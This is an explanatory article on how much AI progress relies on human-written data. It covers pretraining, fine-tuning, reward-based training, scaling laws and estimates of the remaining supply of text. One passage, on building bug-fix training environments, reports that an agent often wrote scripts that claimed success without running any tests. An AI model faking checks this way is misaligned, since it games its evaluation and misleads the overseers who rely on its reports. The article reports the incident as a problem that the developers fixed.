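# How far AI progress depends on human data, and whether later models will depend on it more or less

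## What it means for an AI system to rely on human data

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that read and write text. Developers adjust billions of numerical settings in a model until it predicts human writing well, then adjust them further using examples, judgements and tasks. Recent progress in AI depends largely on patterns that these models learn from people, including grammar, facts, how lawyers lay out arguments and how programmers look for bugs. Researchers disagree about whether later models will depend on such patterns more or less than today's do.

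People disagree partly because they use the word "rely" in different senses. A laboratory can cut the share of human writing in its training data and hire more human experts in the same year, which makes it less reliant on human data in one sense and more reliant in another.

Human-derived data is any training data that originates in people's writing, judgements, demonstrations or recorded behaviour. Examples include a web page, a paid worker's choice between two answers, a programmer's saved edits and film of someone folding a shirt. Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, is hard to classify because it was usually produced using human material.

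### How developers make a current model

Commercial developers disclose little about their data. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for the model of that name, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of the data summary for a sister model, reports that Anthropic describes only one individual dataset in it, the public web archive Common Crawl. Open projects disclose much more. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with most of their training data and documented them in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI did something similar in *Olmo 3* (2025). The largest companies may well mix their data in different proportions than these projects do.

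Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. Training then adjusts the model's settings so that the token the writer used becomes a little more probable. The text comes from people and, lately, in large part from other models. The K2 Team sorted 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents by quality and also drew on Wikipedia, patents, court opinions, philosophy papers and the chat logs of a Linux support channel. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them. These include long solutions to mathematics problems, programming exercises written around snippets of real code, and plans and legal memoranda composed from retrieved web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly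 but does not dependably do what a user asks.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data that resembles the model's later tasks. K2-Horizon's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, worked reasoning, code and recordings of software agents at work. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens at this stage, with 22.5 per cent from a high-quality part of Common Crawl, 5 per cent from web pages heavy in science and engineering, and some from synthetic datasets. People contribute to mid-training largely by deciding which sources deserve more weight and which skills the model lacks. The boundary between mid-training and the next stage, fine-tuning, is loose. MiniCPM's developers, for example, mixed their fine-tuning examples into mid-training, according to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*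 (2025).

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same method on different text. The model learns to imitate chosen answers to requests, in what *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. People once wrote many of these answers, but machines now do a good part of that writing. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and only 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote. The K2 Team took the demonstrations for its final round of fine-tuning mostly from two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation.

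In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request instead of writing one themselves. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings and express them as a score. It can then score the language model's new answers without further human rankings, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this sequence. A simpler variant, direct preference optimization, trains on the preferred and rejected answers and needs no reward model. Anthropic still pays people for this work. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, mentions workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning,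 notes that developers often skip this stage when they train models for reasoning or for work as agents.

For those purposes they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates attempts at problems whose results software can check, such as a calculation with a known answer or code with a test suite, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that pass. All the attempts come from the model. People supply the problems, the known answers and the software in which the model acts, though models now help to build all of these.

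The early stages of training use far more data than the later ones. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training (including practice on long documents) and 45 billion in all later stages. These are about 97, 2.4 and 0.7 per cent of the total.

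### One bug, trained both ways

The training stages use only two kinds of learning signal, imitation and reward, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. Someone reports the crash, and a programmer adds a line that returns zero for an empty list.

Under imitation, the programmer's line is the target. Call the bug report and the old code x, and the tokens of the fix y₁, y₂ and so on. Training raises the sum

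log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of everything before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out the objectives of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and they are the same sum, except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the answer and treats the request as given. Every token of the fix carries a correction. If the model would have returned an error message where the programmer returned zero, training pushes it towards zero, even if the error message would have been the better choice. It also absorbs the programmer's naming habits and, in other examples, the programmer's mistakes.

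When a model is trained by reward, it gets the report and the old code and writes its own fix, which doesn't have to match the programmer's line. A program then runs the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and training raises the average reward over the model's attempts. Suppose it makes 32 attempts, the number the K2 Team used per problem in its training for office work, and four pass. In a common version of the method, training makes the choices in those four more probable and the choices in the other 28 less probable. Any fix that passes the tests earns the same reward, whether it returns zero, returns an error message or rewrites the whole function.

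The reward method can't improve the model on a problem if all 32 attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to strengthen. As *What Broke & Why* puts it, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The method also doesn't work if all 32 attempts pass, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. For this reason, the Olmo 3 developers discarded problems that their model already solved too often, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes in its account of the project's energy use.

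The K2 Team trained on real bug fixes in both ways and drew them from the same human work, GitHub pull requests. These are changes that programmers proposed to shared software, with the discussion around them. For imitation, the team took about 21 million pull requests, left the code as humans wrote it, and had a model write only what the record lacked, mainly the developer's reasoning before each edit. After filtering, this gave 14.6 million documents and 181 billion tokens.

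For reward, the team hid the programmer's fix and had models rewrite the pull request as a task and build an environment that could run the tests. It accepted an environment only if the check failed on the old code and passed with the fix in place. Some 64,000 environments passed validation, and about 38,000 were used in training. Training by reward therefore still depends on people for the software, the bug, the tests and the known fix used to validate the check, although the model is never asked to copy that fix. In early runs, the agent that built the environments often produced a script that reported success without running any test, because such a script was easier to write, and the team had to add further safeguards.

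### Five senses of reliance

In the simplest sense, an AI system's reliance on human data is the amount used to train it, measured as a total or as a share of all training data. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus that includes 10 trillion synthetic tokens, so human data makes up a little over half.

Reliance on human data can also mean how much new improvements depend on it. A model can get nearly everything it starts with from people, while its latest improvement comes from something else. K2-Horizon's largest model scored 11.0 on a benchmark of banking tasks before reinforcement learning, and the version that the team then trained for tool use scored 24.0. That gain came from rewarded attempts, not from more human text to imitate. Within pretraining, too, the K2 Team credits its largest gains to new and varied data, most of it synthetic.

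A model relies on people for information to the extent that what it learned came from them, even if a model wrote the text it was trained on. When the Chinese model Qwen3 writes out a solution that uses Pythagoras' theorem, the text is synthetic, but Qwen3 learned the theorem, the notation and the habit of checking the result mostly from human writing. Training on synthetic text therefore reduces how much human-written text a model relies on, but may hardly reduce how much it relies on people for information.

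Human data is replaceable if a model could have gained the same ability without it, even if the model in fact learned from people. More than 80 per cent of the mathematics problems that the K2 Team collected came from programs that fill in templates, and about 4 per cent of the collection involved testing whether a large number is prime or finding its prime factors. Nobody has to write or answer such problems by hand. It is much harder to see how a model without data from people could learn which apology a Japanese customer would think sincere.

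Finally, resemblance is how human-like the trained model is. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that wrote programming exercises for K2-Horizon, ended 73 per cent of them with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. People also wish each other luck, but no human examiner does it that often. In the bug example, the test score would not show whether a fix that passes every test looks like a colleague's work or like nothing a programmer would write.

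Reliance on human data can rise in one of these senses while falling in another. Suppose a laboratory trains this year's model on 10 trillion tokens of human text and pays experts $10 million to write examples and mark answers. Next year it uses 12 trillion human tokens and 12 trillion synthetic ones, and it pays experts $100 million, mostly to devise hard problems and the checks that score answers to them. The amount of human text has grown, but its share of the training text has fallen from all to half, while spending on experts has risen tenfold. If the experts' problems account for most of the new model's improvement, the laboratory relies more on people for its gains even though human text makes up a smaller share of its data. Quoting only one of these figures would be accurate but could mislead.

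### The two expectations

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect AI to rely less on human data. They predict that AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. In mathematics, coding and science, they say, the knowledge that can be extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

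Other researchers think reliance on human data will probably hold steady or grow. In their view, current models still get most of their abilities from imitating people, and reward mainly improves how the models use those abilities. Some also expect developers to need more human experts as tasks become harder to set and check.

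## How predicting human text produces general abilities

### The objective

During pretraining, one number measures how well a model is doing: its average surprise at the next token. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, this number, called the loss, is

L = −(1/T) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

It is the sum from the bug example, averaged over the tokens and with the sign reversed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds 0 to the sum, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

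Suppose a model is given the text "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is". It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "lower", 0.25 to "higher", 0.10 to "less" and 0.05 to all other tokens together. The writer's next word was "lower", so the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Training then increases the model's internal score for "lower" in proportion to 0.40, the difference between 1 and its probability, and reduces the scores for "higher" and "less" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.25 and 0.10. If the probability of "lower" reaches 0.80 after training on more sentences like this, the loss falls to 0.22.

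As in the bug example, training penalised a good answer, here "less", but over many texts such corrections balance out. If 70 per cent of writers use "lower" at this point and 30 per cent use "less", the model minimises its average loss by giving the two words exactly those probabilities. The minimum is still 0.61, because writers differ and nothing earlier in the sentence shows which word a particular writer will choose.

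### Why a lower loss takes knowledge

A model can lower its loss a good deal by learning which words are common and which follow each other. The remaining loss is concentrated on tokens that depend on facts, such as the year after "The Berlin Wall fell in", or on procedures, such as the digits after "347 + 285 =". To memorise all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, a model would need to be trained on each one, but a model that has learned to carry digits can complete them all. Training isn't guaranteed to find this procedure, but any step towards it lowers the loss on every sum in the corpus.

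Much of the remaining uncertainty is about who is writing. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) isolates this uncertainty with artificial data. Each training sequence comes from a new "language", a small, randomly generated program that emits tokens. The model sees only the tokens, so to predict them well it has to infer from the earlier ones which program is running. The best possible predictor averages the predictions of all candidate programs, weighting each program by how well it explains the tokens so far.

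The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose doctors and laypeople answer a medical question on a forum in equal numbers. If an answer opens with a phrase that 8 per cent of the doctors and 2 per cent of the laypeople would use, the odds are four to one that a doctor wrote it. If doctors go on to name the right drug 90 per cent of the time and laypeople 40 per cent, the model should give the right drug a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. A model that can't tell the two groups apart would stay at 0.65 and have a higher loss. So next-token prediction rewards a model for learning both what doctors know and what laypeople get wrong.

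However, learning a fact or rule lowers a model's average prediction loss in proportion to how often it matters. One that affects one token in ten million barely changes the average.

### More text

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how the loss falls with size in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

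where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable settings in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having a model of limited size, and the third is the cost of having limited text.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.18 and the formula gives these losses:

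| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 2.21 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 2.05 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 1.97 |
| 100 trillion | 0.05 | 1.92 |

Each tenfold increase in text cuts the data term by a little under half, so the same improvement takes more and more text. Unlimited text would bring this model's loss down only to 1.87, and going lower would take a larger model. Developers therefore have to increase model size and text together. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing, but with only 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which did better than Gopher on most tests.

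These numbers made adding more text look like the obvious way to improve models, as long as more was available. But the formula doesn't account for what the text contains.

### Better text

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) showed how much the content of training text can matter for learning a rare construction. They tested models on pairs of sentences, counting an answer as right if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One kind of pair contrasts the grammatical "It was herself that Anna blamed" with the ungrammatical "It was herself that blamed Anna". A model with 124 million parameters got 37.2 per cent of these right after training on 100 million tokens of web text, when guessing would give 50. With a hundred times as much web text, it got 36.2 per cent. Llama-3 70B, which is over 500 times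 larger and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, got only 49.6 per cent.

The researchers then trained a new copy of the small model for each of the nine kinds of pair on which it did worst, replacing 1 per cent of the corpus with text that contained the missing construction. Another model wrote this text as ordinary stories, articles and similar pieces, which included about 3,000 sentences with the construction. Scores rose on eight of the nine. The "herself" pairs went from 37.2 to 78.9 per cent, and with only about 30 example sentences, they still reached 72.3. The largest gain, from 20.9 to 69.4, was on pairs such as "Only the guests whom Tom invited ever complained" and "The guests whom only Tom invited ever complained". The gains came from the examples themselves, since replacing 1 per cent with model-written text that did not target a construction gave no comparable gains.

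Two of the eight improved scores were still below 50 per cent. The ninth kind didn't improve. It tests whether the model links "herself" or "himself" to the right person when another noun is closer, as in "The woman who visited Peter admired herself". The researchers suspect that this rule needs many more examples. They tested only one small model, and they wrote the added text to match the test's sentence patterns. The experiment shows that a shortage of examples caused most of these failures, but not that 1 per cent of well-chosen text would improve a large model's general ability.

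Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing and better algorithms, and count everything that isn't computing as algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge, who works in the field, says he thinks a large part of this remainder is better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and more closely matches the skills that developers test. He also cites Microsoft's small Phi models, which improved greatly at a fixed size, and two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenues of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. He acknowledges that his argument rests on experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new model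 designs on old and new data to see which change helps more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, comes close to that test. It combines seven public model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scores the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale tested, using the 2025 data cut the computing needed to match 2019 performance by a factor of 12, while using the 2025 model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

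The runs were tiny by commercial standards, and careful selection may matter more for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. Much work on model design also went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. The Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and program code, did worse than an older collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The benchmark questions are mostly in ordinary web English, so much of the Pile's text was probably little help, and "better" data in these comparisons partly means data that resembles the test.

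The rival explanation is that a few changes in model design become more valuable as computing grows. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to such changes. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older type of network, the LSTM, in very small runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Together, all the changes could reduce the computing needed at modern scale by a factor of more than 20,000, but that number extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The study also measured loss on text, which may hardly reflect data that developers chose to improve particular skills. Epoch AI concludes that both explanations are partly right, but leans towards better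 data for the latest year, when abilities improved without much growth in training computing.

If data is the larger part, recent gains have depended heavily on what goes into the corpus, but not necessarily on people writing more. Most of the text collections in the Patel experiment were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl. The improvement came from choosing better among pages people had already written.

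### Whether prediction stops at human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a model trained to continue human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, contrary to what many people assume. The model is trained to predict people rather than imitate them, and working out what a particular person did write can be much harder than producing something a person might have written.

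Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, such as 8,633 = 89 × 97. The writer could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. For large enough numbers, no person or computer today can do that. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a paper could read their instruments, while the model has to predict what the instruments showed. Writers also take hours over a page that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computing per token. Even mistakes can be hard to predict, since a model may need to understand both a sum and a pupil's misunderstanding of it to foresee which wrong answer the pupil will give.

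The argument shows that the training objective does not limit a model to human level, since a model could keep lowering its loss long after it had matched every writer, but it is little evidence of how far a real model will get. In a version of rock, paper, scissors where each player sees the opponent's move beforehand in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player who ignores it can win a third of the games without any skill. A model with limited capacity will likewise not learn to predict the large primes, and will improve where the loss is easier to lower. The easiest way to predict a person's habitual mistakes may be to go through the same faulty steps.

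Critics also ask whether a model's best answers depend on reasoning it copied from people. If a model forecasts an election better by writing out an analyst's reasoning than by naming the winner at once, part of its skill consists of steps it copied from analysts, even if some of its predictions are superhuman. The loss alone doesn't show whether a model relies on such steps, and the answer may differ from task to task.

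A perfect predictor of weak chess players would play weakly if asked to continue a game between two of them. It might contain enough knowledge to play better, but something has to draw that knowledge out.

### How a chess model beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves from records of chess games, and the model could sometimes play better than every player in the records. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour its most probable choices, and they proved that such sampling can be enough for a model to surpass the people it learned from.

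Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 per cent divide equally among six different mistakes. A model that picks moves in proportion to these frequencies also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. Low-temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 0.25 the best move has 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each mistake has 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, so after rescaling the model plays the best move 98 per cent of the time. No single player was that reliable, but the players made different mistakes and agreed only on the good move. Concentrating on the most common choice therefore removes most of the errors, as a vote on each move would.

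Averaging fails when players share a mistake. If half of them fall into the same trap, 40 per cent find the best move and the rest scatter, the same setting makes the model fall into the trap about 71 per cent of the time, so it plays worse than the players it learned from. The method also cannot find a strong move that hardly any player would choose. The information behind the stronger play still comes entirely from people, since the model only combines what they already did. Averaging can therefore make a model better than any one of its sources, but it gives no reason to expect discoveries that none of them came near.

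### Models that have read nothing recent

Leaving out some human text is a cleaner way to see what it contributes. Several groups have trained models only on text from before a chosen year. Telling a current model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and also lists Ranke-4B, a family with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. One of the largest such models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its "modern twin", trained on web pages, has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computing, according to the project's page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

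Talkie came close to its twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic. It did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, training on old texts transcribed by ordinary software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people.

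Models also score lower when a test is written in a style they don't know well. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on choosing sensible endings for everyday scenes. When they rewrote suitable scenes in older prose, for example replacing cookies with biscuits baked at the hearth, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Some of the apparent advantage of modern models on such tests therefore comes from familiarity with modern English.

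The models could give almost no facts from after their cut-offs. In a test of historical events by Luo and colleagues, the version of talkie tuned for conversation gave correct details and the right year for 34.5 per cent of events before its cut-off and for none after it. Under looser marking, it scored 0.9 per cent on later events. The few correct answers probably came from modern text that had entered the training data by mistake. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and TypewriterLM learned of the 1964 Civil Rights Act from a journal that the library catalogue dated by its first issue.

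Programming is a harder test, because a model could in principle work some of it out. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short Python programs as examples and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That takes some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but far less skill than programming generally requires.

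More examples close much of the gap. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports training talkie on 100,000 recordings of software agents fixing bugs, then testing it on 446 bugs from real projects. It fixed 4.48 per cent of them, or about 20. The modern twin, after the same training, fixed 5.75 per cent, and the margins of error overlap. This suggests that a model first trained on old books and newspapers can learn to program if it later gets enough demonstrations, so the web text was at least partly replaceable. But both models failed about 95 per cent of the time, and a test this hard could easily hide a large difference between them. The recordings also contain a great deal of modern code and English, so talkie was no longer learning from old text alone.

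In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a small language model could arrive at the number zero by itself. They trained models about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on arithmetic that excluded zero. None could handle zero when first tested on it, including those pretrained on ordinary language. The models improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those pretrained on language needed about half as many as the others.

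## How much human text is left to train on

Training a model on more text lowers its loss, but people have written a finite amount and add to it slowly. How soon developers will run short depends on how much usable text exists and how much each new model uses.

### Estimating the supply

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the amount of public human text. To revise it in 2024, the researchers, who work at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, first estimated the size of Google's index. They searched for 100 words of known frequency and checked how many results Google reported. This gave about 250 billion web pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated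 that these pages hold 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is poor, so Epoch AI assumed that only 10 to 40 per cent of it, after removing duplicates, was good enough to train on. It then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become 102 trillion tokens of distinct text, which count as 306 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

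The original 2022 version put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. It assumed that about half of this text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, and that repeating text did little harm. The estimate rose about thirtyfold, mostly because researchers changed their minds about which text is usable, and it could change a lot again.

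### How much text one model takes

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand by averaging two projections. One assumes that training sets keep growing at their past rate of about 2.4-fold a year. The other is based on how much computing developers will be able to afford. In the combined forecast, the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock is 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

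The second projection relies on a simple relation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND operations. The work on Chinchilla implies that a given amount of computing produces the best model at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

D = √(20C / 6)

For a budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, D is about 41 trillion tokens and N about 2 trillion parameters.

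Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would give the best result for the same training cost. This is called overtraining. The model performs slightly worse, but it is cheaper to run each time someone uses it, and that saving can outweigh the loss. The table shows how overtraining changes the example for the same computing budget.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
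|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 times | 100 | 910 billion | 91 trillion |
| 10 times | 200 | 650 billion | 129 trillion |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 200 billion | 408 trillion |

The amount of text grows with the square root of the overtraining factor, so overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text, which in the example is more than the whole effective stock. Without overtraining, a developer would need 100 times as much computing, 5 × 10²⁸ operations, to use 408 trillion tokens. Epoch AI therefore moved the date earlier, to 2027 if developers overtrain their largest models by a factor of 5 and to 2025 if they do so by a factor of 100. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10 and the 8-billion-parameter version by a factor of nearly 100.

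### The forecast against published models

Enough developers have since published figures for a partial check. If training sets kept growing at the past rate from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table compiled from developers' reports, lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in May 2025, well above that projection. It also lists 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, and 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2.

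Models described in 2026 have fallen behind the trend. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the larger one was trained on 33 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion. Trinity Large's corpus, like K2-Horizon's, includes synthetic text, so it has fewer than 17 trillion tokens of human text.

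None of these models came close to the limit. Even 36 trillion tokens is about an eighth of the effective stock, or about a third of the unique text in it. The most expensive commercial models may be closer, but OpenAI and Google, for example, did not say how many tokens they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Developers have overtrained their models heavily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that training data per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models anyone can download. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters.

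The larger DeepSeek-V4 model shows why this has not used up the text. According to ForkLog, it has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the budget in the example. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter, roughly 34 times the Chinchilla ratio, but only 21 per parameter counting all 1.6 trillion. The 2025 date depended on developers overtraining their most expensive runs by a factor of 100, and this run was far smaller than those.

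Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the slower growth of training runs to a chip shortage and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn computing into performance, so a lack of text may not be the cause. If chips become plentiful and pretraining grows quickly again, the forecast could still prove roughly right.

But developers can run out of good text on a subject long before they run out of text overall. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that developers now filter the web aggressively and repeat selected parts of what remains. For mathematics, code and smaller languages, the available text is often orders of magnitude less than developers have the compute to train on.

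### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a supply of text is to repeat it, and developers already decide how many times to repeat each source. For example, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists how many times the model's developers used each source, including some they considered but left out.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested how well repeated data substitutes for new data in experiments on more than 400 models. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion different tokens.

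They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over 100 billion tokens are worth about 370 billion new tokens, close to the 400 billion processed. Sixteen passes are worth about 1,050 billion new tokens, though the model processes 1,600 billion. More passes can never raise the value above 1,600 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that meaningful gains end at around 16 passes. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes a gain from repetition, so multiplying it again would count that gain twice.

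The formula only lets repetition become useless, whereas in practice it can make a model worse. A model that goes through the same text too often starts to memorise it and predicts unfamiliar text less well, which is known as overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that larger models overfit sooner. They added a penalty to the scaling law, which in its simplest version is

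P × R × N / U

where P is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its text.

The new formula changes how a developer should spend computing. With 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. Under the new one, it is 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger reached a perplexity of 17.73, compared with 19.34 for the smaller. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The result supports their formula at this scale, but these models are hundreds of times smaller than leading ones.

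### Getting more from each token

With better training methods, a developer can use much more computing on the same text before the model overfits. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect this to matter because the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by only 3 per cent. They trained models on just 200 million tokens and studied how low the loss could go with no limit on computing.

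With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Kim and colleagues then strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger models always did better, and extrapolating the trend gave an estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. Lovelace and colleagues later found that strong weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

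Kim and colleagues improved results further by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random settings and trains on the text in a different order, so it may learn patterns that the others miss. Three models of 300 million parameters together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large one. Combining more models, larger models and stronger weight decay gave results that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but training one small model to imitate eight of them kept 83 per cent of the benefit from averaging.

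The 5.17-fold gain is an estimate for unlimited computing, based on a corpus of only 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain would persist with more text, but no one has shown this for trillions of tokens. Even if it did persist, it would cover only a little over two years of growth at current rates, because training compute grows fourfold each year, which doubles the text a model needs under the Chinchilla ratio.

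The method gave a larger gain in mathematics, where good text is scarcer. After general pretraining, Kim and colleagues trained a group of models repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The group outperformed a model given ordinary training on all 73 billion tokens.

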